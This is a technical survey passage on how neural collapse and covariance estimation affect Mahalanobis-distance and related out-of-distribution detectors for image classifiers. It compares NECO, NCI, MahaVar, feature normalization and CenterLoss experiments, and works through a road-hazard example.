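Sharing one covariance across classes can make the monitor miss a hazard in a class whose features vary little. Suppose that in some direction "clear road" has variance 0.01 and "blocked road" has variance 1.99. If the two are equally common, the shared variance is 1. A "clear road" frame that deviates by 1 in this direction is ten standard deviations from its class mean and should add 100 to its squared distance, but with the shared variance it adds only 1. Linderman and colleagues propose giving each class its own covariance but shrinking it towards the shared one, with a strength learned from the data. This could still overfit when there were many features, so they also tried a version that ignores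 correlations between features.

The third assumption is that there are enough examples for the number of features. A shared covariance matrix estimated from $N$ examples in $C$ classes has nonzero variance in at most $N-C$ directions. If there are more features than that, the matrix has no inverse. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, gives zero weight to every direction in which the sample showed no variation, so the monitor ignores new kinds of deviation.

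Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated this effect. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, to recognize requests to a voice assistant from five examples of each type of request, 60 in total. When they estimated the covariance from the same 60 examples, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar requests was 0.850. When they estimated it from about 30,000 examples without changing the network, the AUROC rose to 0.989. The features already separated familiar from unfamiliar requests quite well, but the poor covariance estimate had obscured this.

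Since a deployed system may never have 30,000 examples, they also tried shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{p}\,I.$$

With five examples per class and $\alpha=0.1$, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.944 on the same kind of requests, and from 0.714 to 0.949 with the request types merged into three broad classes. Ledoit and Wolf's formula, which chooses $\alpha$ from the data, did about equally well. Shrinkage made no difference on a dataset with 150 classes and ten examples of each (1,500 in total).

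This problem arises much sooner with separate covariances. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) points out that they are singular at the scale of ImageNet and keeps, for each class, only the 16 directions in which that class's activations are concentrated. This makes the estimates stable, but its score then ignores any deviation outside those directions.

Regularization also changes what the monitor can detect. *COMBOOD* (2026) adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance and notes that a large constant turns the Mahalanobis distance into nearly straight-line distance, which missed the cable in the two-feature example. Whether a constant is large depends on how tightly the classes cluster. Suppose further training shrinks both variances in that example a hundredfold, to 0.01 and 0.0004, and the engineer adds 0.01 to each, giving 0.02 and 0.0104. A deviation in the second feature used to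 count 25 times as much as an equal deviation in the first, and now it counts less than twice as much. Shrinkage with a fixed $\alpha$ avoids this particular problem because the amount it adds falls with the variances.

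## Does tighter class clustering make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect?

A Gaussian monitor treats a deviation of a given size as more unusual when the classes are tight. Neural collapse also spaces the class means evenly, which leaves large empty regions where an unfamiliar input would be easy to detect. Several detectors use this geometry and do well on standard benchmarks. However, experiments that varied how tightly the classes cluster gave conflicting results.

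### The argument for tight clusters

Suppose ordinary road frames have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction in feature space, and a frame of a snowy road lies 3 from its nearest class mean along that direction. This adds 9 to the frame's squared Mahalanobis distance. If further training halves the standard deviation but the snowy frame stays 3 from the mean, it adds 36.

The within-to-between ratio, $r^2/R^2$, roughly indicates how much empty space there is. Here $r$ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a class's members from their class mean, and $R$ is the distance from each class mean to the global mean. At a ratio of 1, a typical image is as far from its class mean as the global mean is, so straight-line distance could not single out an unfamiliar image that landed at the global mean. At a ratio of 0.01, the global mean is ten times as far from the class mean as a typical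 class member is.

Unfamiliar images might land near the middle because they contain few of the patterns that the network has learned to associate with its classes. These patterns move an image's feature towards the mean of the associated class, so an image with few of them should activate the network weakly and stay far from every class mean.

The argument can fail if training also moves the unfamiliar inputs. If the snowy frame's deviation halves along with the ordinary spread, it still adds 9 to the squared distance. If the deviation shrinks from 3 to 0.75, it adds only 2.25, and the frame becomes harder to detect. In general, if training multiplies the ordinary spread by $a$ and the unfamiliar deviation by $b$, it multiplies the contribution to the squared distance by $(b/a)^2$. Tighter clustering therefore helps a Gaussian monitor only if it shrinks ordinary variation more than the differences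 between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs.

### NECO: the share of a feature inside the principal subspace

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, score an input by how much of its feature lies in the directions that the known classes use:

$$\mathrm{NECO}(x)=\frac{\|P\,h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}.$$

Here $P$ projects onto the first $d$ principal components of the training features, which are the directions of largest variance. In a strongly collapsed network, almost all the variance is between classes, so the first $C-1$ components span the class subspace. If the features are centred, class members score close to 1. With 640-dimensional features and ten classes, a feature pointing in a random direction would score only about 0.12, because the class subspace would contain on average 9/640 of its squared length.

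Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and tracked the angle between each class mean and the mean feature of an unfamiliar dataset, either CIFAR-100 or house numbers. The vectors became closer to perpendicular as training continued. Ben Ammar and colleagues propose this as a fifth property of neural collapse, NC5. They prove that if a network has NC1, NC2 and NC5, the mean unfamiliar feature scores zero for some small $d$, while every familiar input scores above zero.

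The theorem is about the average of the unfamiliar features, but a monitor has to judge individual inputs. In a vision transformer, whose features can be negative, two groups of unfamiliar images could lie on opposite sides of the origin within the class subspace and average to zero, even though every image scored 1. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and show plots where most unfamiliar images lie near the origin.

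NECO did better than the Mahalanobis distance in most of the paper's tests. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, NECO's average AUROC against CIFAR-100 and house numbers was 0.913, compared with 0.858 for the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet, a vision transformer's NECO score was multiplied by its largest class score. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, this combined score accepted 27.5% of unfamiliar images, compared with 31.0% for the Mahalanobis distance and 33.1% for the largest class score alone. With SwinV2, another transformer, the combined score again accepted fewer unfamiliar images than the Mahalanobis distance (59.2% against 71.8%), but its AUROC was slightly lower (0.806 against 0.810).

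NECO did worse when the unfamiliar images resembled the training images. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.886, the best of the 14 scores compared. It detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.703, while the network's highest class probability reached 0.754. CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles probably share many patterns with CIFAR-100's classes, so the features of CIFAR-10 images would lie partly inside the principal subspace.

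### The Neural Collapse Inspired detector: alignment and length

NECO does not use the predicted class. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, do use it. NC1 and NC3 together imply that the centred feature $h-\mu_G$ of a training example converges to a positive multiple of $w_c$, the last layer's weights for the predicted class $c$. Their detector, NCI, measures this alignment and adds a term for the length of the feature:

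$$s(x)=\frac{(h-\mu_G)^\top w_c}{\|h-\mu_G\|}+\alpha\|h\|_1,$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's entries and a low score means an unfamiliar input. The first term equals the cosine of the angle between $h-\mu_G$ and $w_c$, multiplied by the length of $w_c$. Liu and Qin add the second term because class means that are far apart must also be far from the centre, and nothing in training pushes unfamiliar features outwards.

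For each class, a threshold on the first term, which measures alignment, accepts an infinite cone around $w_c$. In the road example with two features, a feature at $(-6,0)$ lies far beyond "clear road", on the side away from "blocked road", and the relative Mahalanobis distance flagged it. But its angle to the "clear road" weights is zero, so the alignment term is at its maximum for that class, and the length term raises the score further.

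For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, NCI's average AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets was 0.905 with or without the length term. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose classes cluster less tightly, the length term raised the average from 0.844 to 0.886. Liu and Qin chose $\alpha$ using images of random noise, so tuning on realistic unfamiliar images doesn't explain the gain. NCI had the best average across the two benchmarks, although a nearest-neighbour score did better on CIFAR-10 (0.922) and a method that rescales activations did better on ImageNet (0.903). Alignment was also useful well before full collapse. At epoch 50 of training on CIFAR-10, NCI detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.913 for the highest class probability.

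Liu and Qin also tested NECO on their CIFAR-10 network, and its advantage largely disappeared. NECO's average AUROC was 0.900, against 0.898 for the highest class probability, and it accepted more unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold (49.5% against 37.2%).

### MahaVar: how much the class distances differ

An image that belongs to a class should be close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas an image that belongs to none may be about equally far from all of them. Kim and Yoon use this difference in MahaVar, which adds a variance term to the distance score:

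$$s(x)=-\min_c D_c(\hat h)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[D_c(\hat h)\big],\qquad \hat h=\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

The score is the variance of a single input's distances to the $C$ class means, and a high score means the input is familiar. Under exact collapse, a class member's squared straight-line distance is 0 to its own class mean and a constant $K^2$ to each of the other $C-1$ means, so the variance is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$. An input at the global mean is equally far from every class mean, so its variance is 0. Kim and Yoon prove bounds for the intermediate case in which class members stay within a small radius of their mean.

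The variance term turns out to be closely related to NECO. Suppose the features are centred and have length 1, and the class means form an exact simplex of radius $R$ around the origin. Then

$$\|\hat h-\mu_c\|^2=1+R^2-2\,\hat h^\top\mu_c .$$

Only the last term differs between classes, and it averages to zero because the class means do. For an exact simplex, $\sum_c\mu_c\mu_c^\top=\frac{CR^2}{C-1}P$, where $P$ projects onto the class subspace. The variance is therefore

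$$\frac{4}{C}\sum_c(\hat h^\top\mu_c)^2=\frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\|P\hat h\|^2,$$

a constant times the square of the NECO score. In this idealized case the two scores rank all inputs identically. Neither distinguishes an input at a class mean from one halfway between two classes, as long as both lie inside the class subspace. The distance to the nearest class does distinguish them, which is one reason to keep both terms.

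The frame with the power cable gives another reason. In the two-feature example, its squared distances to the two classes were 25.25 and 55.25, while those of an ordinary frame were 1.25 and 31.25. The cable adds 24 to both squared distances, so their variance is 225 with or without it. Without the rescaling to length 1, the variance term would contain no information about the cable, and the monitor would depend entirely on the nearest-class distance.

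| Average result | Mahalanobis distance | With features rescaled to length 1 | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet, AUROC | 0.802 | 0.878 | 0.886 |
| ImageNet, FPR@95 | 62.9% | 47.4% | 44.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the rescaling, which Müller and Hein had already proposed for trained networks. On ImageNet, the variance alone had an AUROC of only 0.599, but adding it to the plain Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.868, even without rescaling. Kim and Yoon tuned $\alpha$ on validation images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the five test sets. Tuning probably doesn't explain the gain, though, since a version without $\alpha$ did about as well on a ResNet-50 (0.884 against 0.882).

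The benefit also depended on whether the feature space had enough dimensions for the class means to form a simplex, which takes at least 999 for 1,000 classes. The variance term added about 0.012 to the AUROC of two networks with more than 1,000 features, but only 0.003 to that of a vision transformer with 768.

Results for the same method can differ considerably between papers. Liu and Qin report an average AUROC of 0.694 for the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, and Kim and Yoon report 0.881, although both used a ResNet-18 and the same six unfamiliar datasets. Differences in implementation are a likely cause, and their effect can be much larger than the gain from a new detection score.

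The NECO, NCI and MahaVar results compare different scores on the same network. They are good evidence that partly collapsed features contain useful structure, but they don't establish that the same network would detect unfamiliar inputs better if its classes were tighter. Testing this requires changing the amount of collapse.

### Normalizing features during training

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rescaled every penultimate feature to length 1 before it reached the last layer, both in training and in use. With length fixed, the network can separate the classes only by direction, and it collapses much faster. They fitted one Gaussian per class and scored each image by its density, as in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution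 Detection* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports the average AUROC over 15 random initializations of networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network and training | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard, 60 epochs | 0.912 | 0.824 | 0.841 |
| ResNet-18, standard, 350 epochs | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.894 |
| ResNet-18, normalized, 60 epochs | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.904 |
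| ResNet-50, standard, 100 epochs | 0.944 | 0.837 | 0.880 |
| ResNet-50, standard, 350 epochs | 0.955 | 0.871 | 0.894 |
| ResNet-50, normalized, 100 epochs | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.915 |

For ResNet-18, normalization lowered the pseudoinverse measure of NC1 at 60 epochs from 2.69 to 0.17. It also made detection more consistent across the 15 initializations. The AUROC on house numbers ranged from 0.848 to 0.953 with standard training and from 0.924 to 0.961 with normalization.

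Ben Ammar and colleagues cite this result as showing that collapsed models detect unfamiliar inputs better. Haas, Yolland and Rabus, who reported the result, call its connection to neural collapse "not clear" in their follow-up paper, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2023). In the original experiments, detection improved as the networks became moderately collapsed and got worse when they collapsed further, which supports a more qualified conclusion than either description.

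Haas and colleagues followed 15 ResNet-18 networks through 350 epochs of standard training. Over the whole run, detection was better when class means were more evenly spaced, with an absolute correlation of 0.894. This is weak evidence of a causal effect, because almost everything about a network improves in the early epochs. The earlier version of the paper reports no correlation for epochs 150 to 350, when the networks had largely finished learning.

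Haas and colleagues also tested the effect of collapse more directly by taking 15 networks at epoch 50 and replacing the classification loss with a sum of collapse measures. After two epochs, the AUROC had risen by 0.038 on average, compared with 0.008 for control networks that kept the usual loss. The controls gained at most 0.017 over 20 epochs. But nearly all the networks trained directly on collapse began to get worse after about five epochs. To see why, they counted how many unfamiliar images ranked among the 10,000 most familiar-looking images, a cutoff equal to the number of ordinary test images. This count fell at first, then rose by more than 500 within 20 epochs.

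Haas and colleagues infer that the later training pulled unfamiliar images into the class clusters, which in the snowy road example would mean that $b$ had become smaller than $a$. This is plausible, but the count could also have risen because the features of training images tightened faster than those of new ordinary images, a gap that Hui and colleagues found in other networks. The Gaussians would then be too narrow for ordinary test images, and unfamiliar images would replace some of them in the top 10,000. Measuring the position of the unfamiliar features directly would distinguish between the two explanations.

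The decline was much smaller with ordinary training. When Haas and colleagues extended the training of normalized networks from 60 to 150 epochs, the count rose by 54 on average. Extending standard training from 350 to 500 epochs added at most 20. Normalized networks that trained for 350 epochs had slightly better accuracy but substantially worse detection, so Haas and colleagues recommend normalization only with short training. They found that a network's amount of collapse did not predict where its detection would peak.

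Normalization may also help for reasons unrelated to tight clusters. The follow-up paper normalized features in training but used their length before normalization as the score. Since the loss depends only on a feature's direction, its gradient $g$ with respect to the feature $z$ is perpendicular to $z$. A small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient therefore gives

$$\|z-\eta g\|^2=\|z\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2,$$

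so each update makes the feature slightly longer. Haas and colleagues argue that length then records how much the network has adjusted to the patterns in an image, which makes familiar images longer. A ResNet-18 that trained this way for 60 epochs detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.974 and CIFAR-100 images with 0.887. These figures are higher than the 0.938 and 0.881 of the Gaussian score, which discards length entirely.

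Without normalization, NC2 pushes the class means toward equal length, and Haas and colleagues found that feature lengths became less varied during standard training on CIFAR-10. That would explain why NCI's length term added nothing on CIFAR-10 but helped on ImageNet, where collapse was weaker. Stronger collapse can therefore remove information that is useful to a monitor that relies on length.

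### Comparing collapsed and uncollapsed layers

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained a VGG17 network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and measured collapse and detection at various layers, using four unfamiliar datasets. More collapsed layers detected unfamiliar images better (correlation 0.77), but their features were less useful for training a new classifier to recognize unfamiliar classes (correlation −0.60). Collapse and information about the classes both generally increase with depth in such networks, so the 0.77 correlation cannot show which of the two improves detection.

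In their main experiment, Harun and colleagues therefore controlled collapse in two parts of the network. They trained the encoder, which does most of the processing, with an extra loss that kept features spread out by pushing each one away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. After the encoder they placed a projector, a small module with fixed weights in the form of a simplex, which encourages collapse. They found that more collapse in the projector improved detection, while less collapse in the encoder helped a new classifier recognize unfamiliar classes.

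The choice of score limits what the experiment can establish about Gaussian monitors. Harun and colleagues used the energy score, which depends only on the class scores $f_k$:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Unfamiliar inputs should have high energy because all their class scores are low. The encoder's spread-out features may well contain information about unfamiliar images in directions that do not affect the class scores. An energy score does not depend on that information, but a Mahalanobis distance, computed from a Gaussian fitted to the same features, could use it. The experiment is evidence that collapsed layers suit a score based on the classifier's output, but it does not show whether a Mahalanobis distance would also benefit from collapse.

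### Pulling features towards their class centres

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that tighter clustering made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which penalises the squared distance between each training feature and a learned centre for its class. CenterLoss improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

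Ray's detector joins 128 features from an intermediate layer to the 512 penultimate features, rescales the result to length 1 and fits a Gaussian to each class. A small neural network then combines the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance, the highest cosine similarity to a class and the uncertainty of the classifier's prediction.

The difference of 0.0117 is small compared with the usual variation between training runs. In Haas and colleagues' experiments, standard ResNet-18 networks differing only in random initialization varied by up to 0.105 in AUROC on house numbers after 60 epochs, and by 0.072 after 350. Ray's general training setup uses a single fixed random seed. If the comparison rests on one run with CenterLoss and one without, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The average also covers only three unfamiliar datasets, so a drop of 0.035 on one of them would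 account for the whole difference.

One of those datasets was also used to train the detector. The small network learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using 5,000 house-number images, and Ray tested it on the remaining 21,032, so it had already seen that type of image. Lee and Kang found on CIFAR-100 that a rule fitted to one unfamiliar dataset can do much worse on another. The average therefore combines detection of a known type of anomaly with detection of new types, and CenterLoss could affect the two differently.

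Ray suggests that overly tight clusters reduce the margins between classes and distort the covariance that the detector needs. But if every deviation from a class mean shrinks by the same factor, for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, the covariance shrinks to match and the Mahalanobis distances don't change. To have the effect Ray describes, CenterLoss would have to shrink some directions more than others, or bring unfamiliar features closer to the class means by a larger factor than familiar ones. Either is possible, but the difference in AUROC alone doesn't show that either happened.

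### Why the results differ

The experiments changed the clustering in different ways and also used different detectors, so their results may be compatible.

| Experiment | Source of tighter clusters | Detector | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | features normalized in training | Gaussian density, penultimate layer | mostly better after short training, worse after long training |
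| Haas and colleagues | training directly on collapse measures | the same | better at first, worse after about five epochs |
| Harun and colleagues | fixed projector after a spread-out encoder | energy of the class scores | better |
| Ray | penalty on distance to the class centre | learned combination, two layers | slightly worse |

The choice of score probably explains much of the disagreement. An energy score works when the classifier gives familiar inputs a high score for one class and unfamiliar inputs low scores for all classes. Tight, widely spaced clusters help with this, even if collapse erases other differences between images. A Gaussian density can also use differences in directions that the classifier ignores, so collapse can hurt it more by erasing them. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet, those differences were enough to detect house numbers.

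The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. Harun and colleagues compared earlier and later layers of their VGG17 network, whereas Haas and colleagues compared the same layer under different training. A later layer can be better than an earlier one because it has processed the image further, even if additional collapse would make it worse. Ray's detector also uses an intermediate layer, whose features may still separate images that the penultimate layer has merged. This could partly protect the detector from the effects of CenterLoss and may be one reason the drop was small.

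The type of unfamiliar data can change which method detects it better, even when everything else stays the same. For ResNet-50, 100 epochs of normalized training gave a lower AUROC than 350 epochs of standard training on house numbers (0.945 against 0.955), but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (0.894 against 0.871). Similarly, NECO had a large advantage on house numbers but none on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on CIFAR-100. An average over several datasets therefore depends on which ones the researchers chose. None of these benchmarks consists of in-class anomalies like the cable.

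The method of inducing collapse affects which differences between inputs remain in the features. The usual classification loss tightens each class while the network is still learning to tell classes apart, which requires it to respond to many patterns in the images. A loss made only of collapse measures requires only that the class means stay apart. In experiments by Haas and colleagues, training with such a loss did about ten times as much damage as prolonged normalized training, in less than a quarter of the epochs. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* found a related problem, feature collapse, in networks trained with a method that normalizes the class scores instead of the features. Adding a loss term that makes the network sensitive to distances between features improved a wide range of detectors.

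## When does collapse hide an anomaly inside a class?

Whether tighter clustering hides an anomaly depends on what happens to the anomaly's own feature. For the frame with the power cable, further training might shrink the feature's deviation from the class mean in proportion to ordinary variation, shrink it below the constant that the engineer adds to the covariance, or remove it. Detection at that layer becomes impossible only if the deviation is removed.

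### Shrinking, flooring and erasing

Let $\delta=h-\mu_c$ be the cable frame's deviation from the "clear road" mean. Suppose training multiplies every deviation from a class mean by the same factor $a<1$, for ordinary frames and the cable frame alike. The within-class covariance becomes $a^2\Sigma_W$, so

$$(a\delta)^\top(a^2\Sigma_W)^{-1}(a\delta)=\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance doesn't change. In the two-feature example, the cable frame still scores 25.25 at $a=0.1$, so the monitor detects it as well as before. The frame's squared distance to "blocked road" rises from 55.25 to about 3,565, because the class means stay where they are while the covariance shrinks. This greatly increases the classifier's confidence in "clear road".

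Training may also shrink some directions more than others. As long as the same invertible matrix $A$ acts on all deviations, the distance still doesn't change:

$$(A\delta)^\top(A\Sigma_WA^\top)^{-1}(A\delta)=\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta.$$

Straight-line distance is more fragile. If training shrinks the cable direction more than the shadow direction, shadows dominate the distance and the cable drops in the ranking.

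Regularization makes the Mahalanobis distance fragile too. Suppose the engineer adds a constant $\varepsilon$, a floor, to each variance. In a direction with standard deviation $\sigma$, a deviation $\delta$ then contributes

$$\frac{(a\delta)^2}{a^2\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$$

to the score. With a deviation of 4, a standard deviation of 1 and a floor of 0.01, the contributions are:

| Factor $a$ | Variance after shrinking | Variance plus floor | Contribution of the anomaly | Average contribution of an ordinary input |
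|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 15.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The anomaly loses half its score when the variance has fallen to the level of the floor, and nearly all of it soon after.

If the features had only this one direction, a recalibrated threshold would work as well as before, because the scores of ordinary inputs fall by the same proportion as the anomaly's. Detection gets worse when other directions keep their spread. Suppose a second direction keeps a variance of 1, the anomaly looks ordinary in that direction, and the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. At $a=1$ and $a=0.1$, the monitor flags every such anomaly. At $a=0.01$, it flags about 5.5% of them, hardly more than the 5% of ordinary inputs it flags.

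Shrinkage towards the identity matrix avoids this problem when variance falls in all directions together. It gives much less protection when variance falls in only some directions, because the amount it adds depends on the average variance, which the other directions keep high. With $\alpha=0.1$ and variances of 1 and 0.0001, the anomaly's contribution in the low-variance direction is only 0.03.

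If the cable frame and an ordinary frame have identical features, no monitor on that layer can separate them. The limit also has a statistical version. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the features of ordinary and anomalous inputs, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of features. Then a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most $d$, and

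$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\tfrac12+d-\tfrac{d^2}{2}.$$

If $d=0.1$, no score computed from those features can have an AUROC above 0.595.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a classifier may do better on its training distribution by discarding much of the input. Its features may then fail to respond to kinds of variation that were absent from the training data. This limit applies only to the layer being examined. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) proves, for a class of nonlinear networks, that an earlier layer can distinguish subclasses that the final layer merges.

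### Missing information or poor weighting

A low AUROC alone isn't enough to determine whether the features lack the information or the monitor gives it too little weight. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two separately, using four networks trained on ImageNet (two ResNets and two vision transformers) and three unfamiliar datasets. For each pairing of network and dataset, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell familiar from unfamiliar features, and tested it on new examples. Because a real monitor has no such labels, they treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as irreducible error, due to indistinguishable features.

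They attribute part of the remaining error to irrelevant features, directions that add to the distance without separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. To measure this, they computed principal components from familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers it closed almost the whole gap to the oracle, so most of the error that better weighting could remove came from irrelevant directions. Ren and colleagues designed the relative distance for this problem, but it brought the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD, the hardest of the three datasets, which contains photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

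The useful components depended on the anomaly. For one vision transformer, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the monitor clearly worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. An engineer therefore can't choose the right components for a hazard they have never seen.

The regularization floor has the same problem. When Li and colleagues gradually moved the covariance of a ResNet-50's features towards the identity matrix, the Gaussians fitted the familiar data increasingly poorly, yet detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. Heavy regularization presumably helped because the low-variance directions contained mostly noise for that comparison. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, unfamiliar images varied more than familiar ones even along directions with very little training variance, after the nearest class mean was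 subtracted. A large floor would have suppressed that signal.

The oracle is linear, so it is a less strict limit than the word "irreducible" implies. Suppose ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and anomalies have the same mean but a standard deviation of 3. A linear classifier then has an AUROC of 0.5, while distance from the mean has an AUROC of about 0.80. Kamoi and Kobayashi observed this kind of difference, so a Mahalanobis monitor could in principle beat the oracle. A high oracle AUROC is more informative than a low one because it establishes that the layer contains the distinction, though perhaps not in a form that anyone could find without labelled anomalies.

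Larger networks reduced the error only slowly. Li and colleagues tested models up to the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge set of unlabelled images, and the oracle for that model still had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

Li and colleagues' closest example to an in-class anomaly is much smaller. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features landed among those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. Li and colleagues argue that training only on such classes does not push a network to learn the features that distinguish dogs.

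That is a good explanation of the result, but the experiment doesn't show whether the dogs' features were indistinguishable from the cats'. The overlap appears in a plot of the first two principal components, which largely coincide with the class subspace in a well-trained network with three classes. Any animal that the network confidently classifies as a cat would overlap with the cats there. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the dogs could differ from the cats in the other 510 directions while irrelevant variation hides the difference. The oracle's results could distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues report them only for the larger networks.

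### Domain-sensitivity collapse

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, offer a theory of when training erases the information a monitor needs. They consider single-domain data, where all classes share one visual context, such as tissue slides from one kind of microscope. Whatever marks an image as a slide is common to all the classes, so it doesn't help the network tell them apart. Representing it wouldn't lower the loss, and the penalty on large weights discourages it. Variance should therefore concentrate in the class subspace and shrink elsewhere, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Yang and colleagues call this domain-sensitivity collapse and treat exact neural collapse as its extreme form, which they consider "optimal for classification but catastrophic for OOD detection".

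A linear model shows how collapse can hide an anomaly. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the input be $x=y\,u+s$, where $u$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes $z=Ax$ and minimizes a classification loss plus a penalty on its weights. Weight on directions perpendicular to $u$ increases the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best $A$ maps those directions to zero. If an anomaly changes the input by $\delta$ perpendicular to $u$, then $A\delta=0$ and the anomalous input has the same feature as the ordinary one.

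The derivation also assumes that the variation along $u$ is unrelated to the variation in other directions. Suppose instead that glare brightens the road and the sky together. The brightness of the sky doesn't show whether the road is clear, but it helps the network correct for glare on the road, so the best $A$ will respond to the sky. The assumption isn't needed for a direction in which the training data never vary, as might be true of a new kind of hazard. Even then, a deep network differs from the linear model because it reuses the same edge and texture detectors across many objects, so those detectors can respond to the edges of a cable.

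*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) similarly argues that detectors fail on simple geometric structures because neural collapse compresses the features' energy into a few directions. Both arguments depend on whether this compression removes the anomaly's deviation or only shrinks it.

The main theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns a different monitor from the Gaussian one. Its score is the straight-line distance from a feature to its $k$-th nearest training feature. Let $P$ project onto the directions in which ordinary features vary most and $P_\perp$ onto the rest. If the average of $\|P_\perp z\|^2$ is at most $\tau^2$, and familiar and unfamiliar features differ by at most $\epsilon$ inside the main directions, the theorem states that

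$$W_1(\text{familiar scores},\ \text{unfamiliar scores})\le L_k\epsilon+4L_k\tau^2,\qquad L_k\le 1.$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The theorem's bound fails in a simple case. Suppose collapse is exact, so every ordinary feature lies at its class mean, and every unfamiliar feature lies 0.1 from a class mean in a direction outside the main ones. Then $\epsilon=0$ and $\tau=0.1$. Ordinary inputs score 0 and unfamiliar ones score 0.1, so the distributions are 0.1 apart, but the theorem allows at most 0.04. The bound is wrong because the proof bounds squared distances, while the score is not squared. A bound proportional to $\tau$ would be correct, and the general argument would still hold.

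The other, more serious problem for the conclusion is that the monitor in this example separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however small $\tau$ is. A small Wasserstein distance means the scores are close in absolute terms, but detection depends on how close they are relative to the spread of ordinary scores, which collapse also shrinks. Multiplying all features by 0.001 would shrink the Wasserstein distance a thousandfold and leave the AUROC unchanged.

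For the Mahalanobis distance, Yang and colleagues rely on regularization. With a constant $\lambda$ added to the variances, the directions outside the main ones contribute at most

$$\frac{\|P_\perp(z-\mu_c)\|^2}{\lambda}$$

to the score. This is the floor from the table above, and it makes the contribution small only if $\lambda$ is large compared with the squared deviation. A deviation of 0.1 can contribute up to 100 when $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The argument also requires that unfamiliar inputs, and not only familiar ones, have very little energy outside the main directions, where energy means the squared length of that part of the feature.

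Yang and colleagues' own measurements cast doubt on that requirement. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on eight single-domain datasets with five splits of each, leaving out roughly a third of the classes every time. In 38 of the 40 splits, unfamiliar images had more energy outside the main directions, on average, than familiar ones. They list this result among the predictions of their theory, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the energy is negligible for both groups. A difference in averages also doesn't show how well this energy would separate individual images.

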